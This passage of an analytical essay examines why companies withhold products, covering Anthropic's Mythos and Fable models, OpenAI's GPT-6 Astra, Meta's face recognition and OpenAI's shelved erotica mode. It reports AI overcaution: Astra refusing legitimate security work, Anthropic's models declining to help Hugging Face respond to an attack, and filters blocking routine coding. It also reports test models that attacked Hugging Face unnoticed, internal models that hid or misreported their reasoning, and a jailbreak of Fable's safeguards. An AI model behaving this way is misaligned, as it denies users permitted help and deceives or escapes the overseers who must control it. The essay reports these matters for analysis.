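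An outsider can't tell from capacity in 2025 whether Anthropic withheld Mythos because it couldn't run the model for the public. That depends on how many computers Anthropic could spare in April 2026 and how many Mythos needed. OpenAI's memo was also written for investors, while both companies were preparing to go public. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* described the memo as probably a response to Mythos.

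The explanation is still plausible. Anthropic released a public model of this class in June at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). *Behold Mythos!* adds that subscribers might have to spend usage credits on it after June 23. A company with plenty of spare computing capacity would have had less reason to ration the model.

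But a shortage of computing capacity doesn't explain the terms Anthropic set in April. If it had only wanted to save capacity, it could have charged a high price or capped each customer's use, and it would have had no reason to stop its partners from using the model for ordinary programming. Its offer of $100 million in credits is weaker evidence against a shortage. Split equally among 50 partners, the credits come to $2 million each, which may have been easy to supply compared with public demand.

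### Whether the warning was marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". In July, a security expert told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic's warnings were hype designed to help it corner the market (*Security expert*, 2026).

Anthropic had something to gain. The announcement drew attention to a model that nobody else could match at the time, and Project Glasswing gave very large potential customers access to it. OpenAI regards selling AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

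OpenAI soon adopted a similar policy. Altman announced that it would first offer its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, "to critical cyber defenders", according to *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. OpenAI may have decided the danger was real, or it may have noticed that security customers like exclusive access. Its decision therefore doesn't show what motivated Anthropic, but it makes Altman's criticism less persuasive.

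The outside tests are evidence against the claim that the warnings were pure hype, but a company can be sincerely worried and still enjoy the attention. Anthropic's actions over the following months provide some evidence of whether it would have withheld the model without the publicity, or released it if the publicity had been the only reason not to.

### From Mythos Preview to a public version

In April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. According to its announcement, quoted by Willison, it hoped eventually to release models of the same class, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It has since offered most of these models in pairs, with a filtered version for the public and a less restricted one for approved users:

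| Date in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | None | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Suspended | Suspended |
| Later in the summer | Fable 5, with stricter filters | Mythos 5 |
| By September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about a sensitive cybersecurity topic, the system passes the question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

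Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly Anthropic had moved from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version. The nine-week gap is consistent with using danger as a sales pitch, since a company doing that might well release the product while people were still talking about it. But in April Anthropic had already described its plan to release a filtered model, so the release doesn't contradict its warning.

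The speed raises doubts about how strict Anthropic's standard was. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, evidently published shortly before Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. Anthropic may have been close to finishing them, or it may have settled for weaker safeguards than it had wanted.

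Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, and initially planned to pass such requests to a weaker model without telling the user. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company gave the danger of faster AI development as its reason, while critics suspected that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Marketing is a poor explanation for a restriction that customers weren't meant to notice, but commercial self-interest remains a good one. Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible after AI developers objected.

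### The US government's restriction

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had reportedly heard that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards meant to block Fable's hacking abilities.

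Anthropic objected to the order. It acknowledged that jailbreaks were possible, but argued that probably no developer could prevent them all and that Fable's safeguards worked much better than those on any earlier model. Outsiders can infer that Anthropic's release threshold allowed some risk of attackers getting through, because it had released Fable 5 without thinking the safeguards were unbreakable.

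The order is weaker evidence of how dangerous Fable was. On June 22, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios could not establish why OpenAI was able to go ahead while Anthropic was still under export controls (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). OpenAI offered its model only to selected users, which could explain some of the difference in treatment, but the controls also covered Mythos 5, which was restricted too.

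Anthropic later restored both models. According to *Fable 6*, the company added filters that would temporarily send even some routine coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable 6* calls this "really stupid" and describes the Amazon jailbreak as little more than a request to fix some code. Fixing and exploiting a flaw both start with finding it, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers can also block ordinary programmers. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepted that Anthropic's cautious rollout was justified, but described the jailbreak as a reminder that guardrails on a public model can fail.

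Anthropic's April warning may have made the restriction more likely. The Center for AI Safety points out that the company had judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public. If users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, officials could cite that judgment as a reason to step in. CSET had noted that signals can be "inadvertently costly". But any added risk of restriction isn't evidence that the warning was sincere unless Anthropic foresaw it in April.

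### What the paired releases reveal about April

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, they should cost about the same to run. Anthropic was already running that model for the public, so a shortage of computers can't explain why it withheld the less restricted version. The two versions differed in their safeguards, and Anthropic most likely kept them on for the public because it feared misuse and being blamed for it.

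The pair is weaker evidence about April, when Anthropic offered no public version. The company might have had too few computers then, and by June have acquired more or learned to run the model on fewer. It might also have had two reasons to withhold Mythos Preview in April, each enough on its own.

Suppose the chance that Anthropic would restrict Mythos 5 in June was 90% if fear of hacking had contributed to its April decision, and 45% if that decision had been only about computing capacity. Even in the second case, Anthropic could have become worried later or decided that exclusive access sold well. The likelihood ratio is two, which would raise the probability that fear of hacking mattered in April from 50% to 67%. Anthropic's rule that partners use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity should raise that probability further.

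The June pair is better evidence of Anthropic's own views than the later ones, because Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos 5 before officials ordered it to do anything. Government interest was already growing, though. The week before, President Trump had signed an order that asked companies to share new models with the government 30 days before general release. After officials issued their order to Anthropic later in June, the company had a strong legal and political reason to appear careful about hacking abilities, whatever it believed about the danger.

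Anthropic has kept the same arrangement since. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, and kept Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's base price, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On October 6 it expanded a program that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, according to the program page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version.

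Anthropic has kept up this restraint for seven months, which is a long time for a publicity stunt because the news value of a dangerous model fades. But most customers can now buy Fable and lose only the abilities that its filters block, so the restraint costs Anthropic much less revenue than it did in April, when the company sold no such model to the public.

The evidence fits a real fear of hacking better than it fits a shortage of computers or a desire for publicity alone. A shortage may have made the April decision easier, and Anthropic surely knew the announcement would attract attention. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have withheld the model with plenty of computers and no publicity to gain.

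### How OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI made a similar decision for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Forlini reports that OpenAI said Astra was the first model it planned to release that reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Under the right conditions, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. In one internal test on 20 serious vulnerabilities, Astra also discovered two new ones and used them in an attack.

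OpenAI planned to release the model "soon" but reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group that included the US government and organizations protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI would widen access through a program called Daybreak Blue once it was confident the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much.

Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI could point to a published danger level that its model had reached. This makes the decision look less like an improvised publicity move, although OpenAI both wrote the framework and rated the model. OpenAI also had a recent accident to explain its caution. In July, models it was testing, which did not include Astra, planned and carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

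A spokesperson said Astra was weeks late because OpenAI had paused everything after the attack and then taken extra time to make the launch safe. Only the extra time reflects a judgment about Astra. The general pause would have delayed a harmless model too, so an outsider who treated the whole delay as evidence of Astra's danger would overestimate OpenAI's concern.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cybersecurity test, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It acknowledged that Astra might also refuse legitimate security work. Hugging Face had this problem during the July attack. Anthropic's models refused to help it respond, so it used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Restricting a model can therefore leave defenders who aren't on the approved list worse off.

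By early December, only three months after this line of models had reached the framework's highest danger level, OpenAI was offering the public a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. But a public release can leave the strongest hacking abilities restricted, as happened with the Fable models, so an outsider would need to know which abilities OpenAI had unblocked before concluding that it was less worried.

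## Checking a reading against internal records

Outsiders rarely find out whether they correctly interpreted a company's decision to withhold a product. Occasionally, someone leaks a memo, a lawsuit reveals private messages, employees talk to a reporter, or a law requires a company to report on its models. These records are the best available check on an outsider's interpretation, but each contains only what someone chose or was required to disclose.

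### What each kind of record can prove

The table begins with the records that can reveal most about why a company held a product back.

| Record | What it can prove | How it may be selective |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from a lawsuit | What people wrote to each other at the time | Each side picks what helps its case, and the judge limits the subject |
| Leaked documents | The same, if they are genuine | The leaker picks the document and the reporter picks the sentences |
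| Sworn testimony | What a witness remembers, after hostile questioning | One side chose the witness |
| Staff accounts given to reporters | What some employees saw or feared | Worried or angry employees are more likely to talk |
| Disclosures required by law | Test results and the company's official position | The company writes them for outsiders, with its lawyers' help |
| Software that outsiders can inspect | That the company built something | It contains almost nothing about motives |

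Internal documents rank highest because their authors wrote to colleagues before knowing how the decision would turn out. They can still mislead, since a manager who wants approval for a product may play down its dangers. Companies that fear lawsuits may also avoid writing their worries down, so a file without warnings is weak evidence that a company had no concerns.

How the evidence ranks depends on the question. Software is the weakest evidence of a company's motives but the best evidence that it had a product to withhold.

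Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, "pre-existing internal materials" for a report on sabotage risks. Anthropic's staff hadn't written these materials for METR, so they had less chance to tailor them to what a reviewer would want to see.

### What outsiders concluded about face recognition

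A face search engine takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of the same person, which often lead to a name. *Too dangerous* (Allyn, 2023) describes two small companies that offered one. Clearview AI sold its engine to police forces, and PimEyes let anyone use a basic version for free. Google and Meta had built similar technology but withheld it.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who studies face recognition, told Allyn that the large companies' willingness to pass up so much money showed "how radioactive and corrosive facial recognition is". This is the usual inference from a withheld product, and the amount of money forgone strengthens it.

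The small companies' behavior was already a reason to be cautious about that reading. PimEyes had about 12 staff and nothing like Google's other businesses to protect. It also blocked access in 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because it feared that governments would use its search engine against protesters. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on face recognition, says Google's Eric Schmidt had a similar fear about dictators. The two companies apparently recognized the same danger, but PimEyes blocked some countries while Google withheld the product everywhere.

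### What Google's chairman said in 2011

Just after moving from chief executive to executive chairman, Schmidt told a conference on May 31, 2011, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He cited privacy concerns and said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

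The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog doubted Schmidt's statement, but one part of it deserves more trust than the other. He had an obvious reason to present Google as responsible. He had less reason to make up a tool for identifying strangers, since admitting to one invites suspicion.

His other remarks leave the motive unclear. Earlier that month, he said that building a database of faces would be "crossing the creepy line" (Spak 2011, *Google*). People can find a product creepy because it is dangerous or just because they dislike it. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* attributed the decision to widespread criticism of how Google had handled privacy in earlier launches, which would make the decision partly about reputation.

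In a later talk, Schmidt said Google's tool had a 50% chance of identifying someone from a front-on photograph if at least 13 pictures of that person were online (Star Tribune). That would be a poor success rate for an app that labels holiday photographs, which may have made Google's decision easier. But the tool could still have done harm, because a stalker could photograph the same person again if the first attempt failed.

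### What Facebook built and what it told the public

Facebook began using face recognition in 2010 to suggest names for people in users' photographs. In December 2017, its deputy chief privacy officer wrote in *Should I Be Afraid of Face Recognition Technology?* (Sherman, 2017) that the company had "no plans to introduce" features that tell strangers who someone is. Sherman added that people had often raised this concern when Facebook researched new features. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that Facebook had never built such a feature.

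Facebook employees had built an app that identified people through a phone's camera. According to Business Insider's *Facebook built a facial recognition app that let employees identify people*, staff saw it presented as an example of future innovations at a company meeting in late 2015. The app took three to five seconds to show a person's name and profile picture.

Accounts conflict on whether Facebook's face recognition tool worked on strangers. One source said that a 2016 test version could identify anyone on whom Facebook had enough data, and that the company later restricted it to the user's friends. A Facebook spokesperson said it had only ever recognized employees and friends who had turned face recognition on. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarizes a later New York Times report in which engineers claimed that tools at Google and Facebook could name any face. That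 supports the first account, but engineers may exaggerate what they have built.

Sherman's promise could still be literally true, because it covered what Facebook planned to release to the public, not what its staff had tried. Outsiders reading a company's denial should check which of the two it covers.

### What Andrew Bosworth told staff in 2021

In February 2021, employees asked Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's hardware division, about face recognition in the company's planned smart glasses. According to BuzzFeed News, he replied, "Legally, the answer might be no", and mentioned an Illinois law under which companies can owe money for scanning residents' faces without consent. He also said the glasses would "survive and thrive" without the feature, though it could help people who have trouble remembering faces.

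The Independent quotes another part of the discussion, in which Bosworth said both the benefits and the risks were "so clear" and that nobody knew how to balance them. After the remarks leaked, he wrote publicly that the feature had some good uses if the public and regulators could be comfortable with it.

Bosworth was speaking to colleagues, so his remarks are better evidence than a press release. They show that he saw a danger to other people, but also legal exposure and little commercial need for the feature. Either of those last two could have been enough to keep it out of the glasses. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) reports that the company tried to put face recognition into its first Ray-Ban glasses and dropped the plan over technical challenges as well as ethical questions.

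In November, the company, by then called Meta, shut down face recognition on Facebook as well. About 640 million people had opted in. Fortune (2021) noted that the company was facing perhaps its worst publicity crisis, after a whistleblower's documents showed that it often knew about harms and did little. Meta also faced legal danger, eventually paying $650 million to settle a lawsuit by Illinois users and agreeing in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion.

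### The memo about launching while critics were busy

In February 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal memo that Meta's hardware division wrote in May 2025. The memo described a feature called Name Tag, which would tell people wearing Meta's glasses who they were looking at. Staff acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" in the memo, according to The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*.

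They also planned to launch during a "dynamic political environment", when groups they expected to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. They intended to offer the feature first at a conference for blind people and then to the general public. Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* points out that Meta didn't do this in 2025.

The memo shows that a company can see a risk and still let the expected backlash decide the timing. Suppose a face-recognition feature would bring a net gain of $60 million, and the company counts the expected harm to other people as a cost of $25 million. It expects a backlash to cost $50 million if privacy groups give the launch their full attention, and $20 million if they are busy:

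- critics paying attention: $25 million + $50 million = $75 million, so the company waits
- critics busy: $25 million + $20 million = $45 million, so it launches

The company expects the same harm in both cases. While it waits, an outsider would be right to conclude that it sees a danger, but wrong to conclude that it considers the feature too dangerous to sell. Neither the $25 million of harm nor the $50 million backlash would have stopped the launch alone. The company waits because of the two together, so its concern about harm does matter, but it would launch despite that concern if the news changed.

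The memo is limited evidence because it came from one division, whose staff wanted to ship a product, and the public has seen only a few sentences of it. Meta's most senior executives may have judged the risk differently. Three people involved in making the glasses also told The Times that face recognition would set the glasses apart from a competing OpenAI product, so Meta's expected gain may have risen since 2021.

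Meta told The Independent that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach if it released anything. It added that some products of this type were already on sale, the same marginal-risk argument that other companies use in their safety frameworks.

### The code in Meta's app

On June 4, 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that much of the system was already on users' phones. The code was in the Meta AI app, which had more than 50 million downloads and is needed for key features of the glasses. Meta had added core parts as early as January, a month before it told reporters it was thinking through its options.

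The app contained three AI models. One detected faces, one cropped them and one turned them into a faceprint, a set of numbers that identifies a face. The app would compare each faceprint with others stored on the phone, alert the wearer to a match and save the faces it didn't recognize. Meta had not switched any of this on. Two outside security researchers examined the app and reproduced key parts of the analysis. One of them, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought the feature seemed "nearly ready to go".

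This evidence mostly rules out a capability gap by 2026, although code can't show how accurately the feature would have worked. The app also didn't reveal whose faces it would recognize. People familiar with the plans had told The Times that Meta was considering recognizing the wearer's contacts, and possibly strangers with public Instagram accounts. Recognizing strangers would be much more dangerous, since it could help a stalker identify someone in the street.

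Meta removed nearly all the code the next day. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said Meta couldn't explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist", WIRED reported. Stone also complained that the first article didn't say the feature was not enabled until the fourth paragraph, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*. Bosworth, now chief technology officer, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest" but didn't identify an error. Stone told WIRED that Meta had made no final decision.

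Stone's claim is true if a feature means something customers can use, and misleading if it means something engineers have built.

Meta denied that the timing of the removal was related to the article, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). If Meta updated the app weekly, it would have released about 20 updates between January and early June. If it had planned the removal anyway, the chance that it would fall in the first update after the article would be about 5%. If the article prompted the removal, the chance might be 50%. That likelihood ratio of ten would raise the probability that Meta was reacting to the article from 50% to 91%. Meta would then have been reacting to publicity, since it knew no more about the feature's dangers on June 5 than on June 3.

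In July, Bosworth confirmed that Meta was still considering face recognition for the glasses. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him saying that blind users' most common request is to know who is in the room. He said they wanted to recognize people they already knew and weren't asking for a central face database. A version limited this way would be safer, so the limit could reflect a judgment about risk. It would also be easier to defend in public, and Pixel Envy thought the earlier plan to begin with blind users was cynical.

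The records make it possible to grade the explanations an outsider might have offered for the missing feature:

| Explanation | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Meta couldn't build it | Partly true in 2021, but much less plausible by 2026 |
| Meta feared the law | Supported by Bosworth's remarks and the two settlements |
| Meta saw no serious danger | Contradicted by Bosworth's remarks and the memo |
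| Meta thought it too dangerous to sell | Contradicted by the memo's launch plan |
| Meta feared a backlash | Supported by the memo and probably by the removal of the code |

Hartzog was therefore right that large companies saw a serious problem with face recognition. But at Meta, the problem turned out to be one that better timing might solve. The records contain much less about Google, where the main evidence is still what Schmidt chose to tell audiences.

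### Whose belief a decision reveals

People in one division wrote the memo, and others at Meta may have disagreed with them. The same difficulty arises at AI companies whose staff disagree about the models they build.

Mills's Axios report of November 24, 2026, relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it.

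Some sources inside the companies thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Insiders also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited Anthropic's delay in training a recent model. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that staff were worried.

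Two dozen sources can show that a serious internal debate exists, but not how many employees share the fear. For example, two companies might have 10,000 employees between them, of whom 500 are very worried. If 4% of the worried employees and 0.05% of the others talk to a reporter, the reporter will hear from about 20 worried people and 5 others. About 80% of the sources would then be worried, compared with 5% of the staff. The real share of worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI may be much higher, given that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed July's petition for a slowdown.

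A few leaders make the release decisions, so if the employees who spoke to Axios are right about those leaders, a release would show only that the leaders see less danger or care more about profit.

Withholding a model can also mislead outsiders about who is worried. Suppose a chief executive thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and would accept up to 5%, but 200 engineers threaten to resign if the company releases it. The company withholds the model because it can't do without them. An outsider would correctly conclude that somebody at the company was worried, but might think it was the chief executive.

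### What the Musk trial revealed about a release

In a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the company's charitable mission in order to make money. The case brought out private texts, emails and a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Much of this concerned who controlled the company and why it had changed, but one witness described a specific release.

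Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she objected because the company needed to establish reliable safety procedures before the technology became more powerful, although she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk.

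According to Campbell, OpenAI's reviewers had not yet evaluated the version of GPT-4 in Bing when it was released, though an outsider might have assumed they had judged it safe. A release can therefore happen before the people responsible have formed a view, especially when a partner company controls the product.

Campbell's testimony is stronger than an anonymous account because she gave it under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question her. They got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's xAI. But Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, so the jury heard about a release that suited their case, which smoother releases would not have done.

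The judge narrowed the record further by telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. That outcome settled a dispute about OpenAI's mission and doesn't show whether the company's safety reviews worked.

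### What disclosure laws leave hidden

Disclosure laws produce records on a schedule, unlike leaks and lawsuits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, in addition to the risk summaries described earlier. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which may lead more staff to come forward.

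Both laws concern severe risks from the most advanced models, so they would not have made Meta publish anything about face recognition in its glasses. The public also learns little from them about models that a company uses only internally, because California's summaries of internal use are confidential.

Even officials may not learn much. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal use a developer should disclose. Nor does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although it does call for a description of how the company has used a model, including to develop other models. They propose a list of disclosures, several of which would help an outsider test explanations for a withheld model:

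| Proposed disclosure | What it would help an outsider judge |
|---|---|
| The share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models | Whether the company prefers to spend scarce computing power on its own research |
| How the model's abilities differ from those of public models, for example in hacking | Whether there is a new danger for the company to fear |
| How long the model works without human direction | How far the company trusts it to act alone |
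| Which internal uses the company prohibits | What the company worries about inside its own walls |

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish some of this. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal research could alert rivals to a breakthrough and push them to speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to regulators or auditors and publishing summaries. Their list doesn't include the company's reason for not releasing the model, so outsiders would still have to infer it.

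### Why internal use limits the inference

That reason will be harder to infer if companies routinely keep their best research models to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half predicted that companies would keep research-capable models internal. More broadly, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

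Their reasons were mostly commercial. Protecting a competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews and limited computing power in 10. Worries about security or the technology spreading came up in only six, and some of those were about rivals copying a model. But in 10 interviews people mentioned financial pressure to release, and in seven they mentioned that governments might step in to stop companies keeping such models to themselves.

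The sample is small and not representative. Of the 25 participants, 11 worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, and 10 joined through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The participants were also predicting what companies would do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what a company did.

If they are right, a model's absence from the market will become weaker evidence that its maker is worried. In the earlier example, learning that a company had withheld a finished product raised the chance that it was worried from 30% to 77%, assuming that only 10% of unworried companies would withhold one. If 60% did so to keep their research models for themselves, the chance would rise only to 36%.

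## A complete reading, step by step

In October 2025, Sam Altman promised that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for age-verified adults. Eleven months later the feature still had no launch date, although other companies had offered sexual or romantic chatbots since before the announcement. An outsider might conclude that OpenAI had come to see such chatbots as too dangerous. The case is good practice for the whole procedure because reporters learned a lot about the plan and nearly every competing explanation applies.

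The checks from earlier sections work best in this order:

1. Describe the decision exactly.
2. Ask whether the product was ready ("Agent features").
3. Check the law and the company's liability ("Image generation").
4. Work out what the company had to gain or lose ("Voice cloning").
5. Ask whether holding back brought useful publicity ("Models announced as too dangerous to release").
6. Date the rivals' moves ("When one company's release changes another's decision").
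7. Look for documents ("Checking a reading against internal records").
8. State a conclusion with a probability.

A reader may learn at an early step why a company didn't deploy a product. If the product never worked or a law banned it, the later steps will add little to the explanation.

### Describe the decision exactly

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI said it was exploring sexual content for "age-appropriate contexts" |
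| August 2025 | Altman said OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" |
| October 14, 2025 | Altman promised erotica for verified adults in December |
| December 2025 | OpenAI missed that date and aimed for the first quarter of 2026 |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postponed the launch again and gave no new date |
| March 26, 2026 | News broke that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely |
| September 2026 | ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, and the plan had no date |

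The first entry comes from Michigan Public (2024) and the last from a Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had planned to let ChatGPT write erotic text at launch but still block erotic images, voice and video, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

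The reasons for OpenAI's three decisions differ. In December, Altman had just declared a "code red" in response to a new Google model, delaying several projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026) links the first postponement to the code red and to age verification. In early March, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", but added that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Later that month, OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything.

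The third decision is the one to explain, because it dropped the launch while the first two only changed its date. The claim to test is that OpenAI dropped the launch because of risk, and would have kept its plan if its leaders had thought the feature safe for users. The alternative is that OpenAI would have shelved the feature even if they had thought it safe.

The reading starts at a probability of 50%, which favors neither side. Each piece of evidence then gets a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds. The ratios are the author's judgments, and another careful reader would choose somewhat different ones.

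### Ask whether the product was ready

According to Futurism, OpenAI was still going ahead with the feature after the delay in early March. It had a working chatbot and years of experience with text, so it probably had the basic ability to build it.

OpenAI did have trouble building this version. Two people told the Financial Times that the company struggled to train models that had previously avoided erotica, and to remove illegal content such as bestiality and incest, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that the illegal scenarios appeared when engineers used training data that included sexual material.

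These faults gave OpenAI a reason to wait even if it wasn't worried about users, so they count against the claim, but only slightly, because keeping illegal material out is also a safety problem. A likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers the probability from 50% to 44%.

The feature also depended on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the software at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would have given as many as 12 million of them access to erotic chats. Even a 1% error rate would have given access to as many as a million.

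Mistaking a 15-year-old for an adult matters mainly because of what the 15-year-old could then read. If the content were harmless, OpenAI could have launched with the same error rate. The errors are therefore evidence about risk, though an outsider could mistake them for a simple quality problem. They belong with the internal warnings below, which come from the same newspaper report.

### Check the law and the company's liability

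Erotic writing for adults is legal in OpenAI's home market, and OpenAI held the feature back everywhere, so a ban in one country doesn't explain the decision. The danger came from lawsuits. The Next Web counts at least eight that accuse ChatGPT of contributing to users' deaths, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine. In the week it shelved the plan, OpenAI listed these suits in an investor document among the top risks to its business. Several US states had also passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children and teenagers.

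Lawyers could therefore have stopped the feature whatever the leaders thought of its effects. But the lawsuits are about people harmed after long conversations with ChatGPT, and a company worried about its users would fear the same harm. Legal danger also hadn't stopped Altman from making the October promise. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* points out that he made it soon after accusations that ChatGPT had caused teenagers and adults to harm themselves. A ratio of 0.8 lowers the probability to 39%.

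### Work out what the company had to gain or lose

In August 2025 Altman said that a "sex bot avatar" would "juice growth" and that OpenAI had been tempted, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. If OpenAI had still expected sexual content to bring a lot of growth in March 2026, shelving the feature would have meant giving up that growth, which would have been good evidence of concern.

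By then, some investors were asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", The Next Web reports. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes OpenAI as preparing to go public and turning toward business customers, who want software that writes text and automates work.

OpenAI also shut down its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT within days of shelving the erotica plan. It described both Sora and the erotic chatbot as "side quests". Neither Sora nor the shopping feature would have exposed teenagers to erotic chats, so OpenAI was evidently dropping consumer projects for other reasons, which could have led it to shelve the erotica feature even if the feature were harmless.

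Suppose OpenAI had a 30% chance of cutting two other consumer products that week if it was retreating from such products generally, and a 15% chance if concern about users had decided the fate of the erotica plan. The ratio is 0.5, which lowers the probability that concern about users decided it to 24%. Experts who spoke to Axios disagreed about the cause. Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania saw "a pure business decision", while Jessica Ji of CSET pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

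### Ask whether holding back brought useful publicity

OpenAI said too little about the hold to have been seeking praise for its restraint. It confirmed the Financial Times' report rather than announcing the hold with a statement about responsibility, and when the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

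Shelving an erotic chatbot doesn't advertise a powerful model, so publicity was never a likely motive and ruling it out adds little evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the probability to 26%.

### Date the rivals' moves

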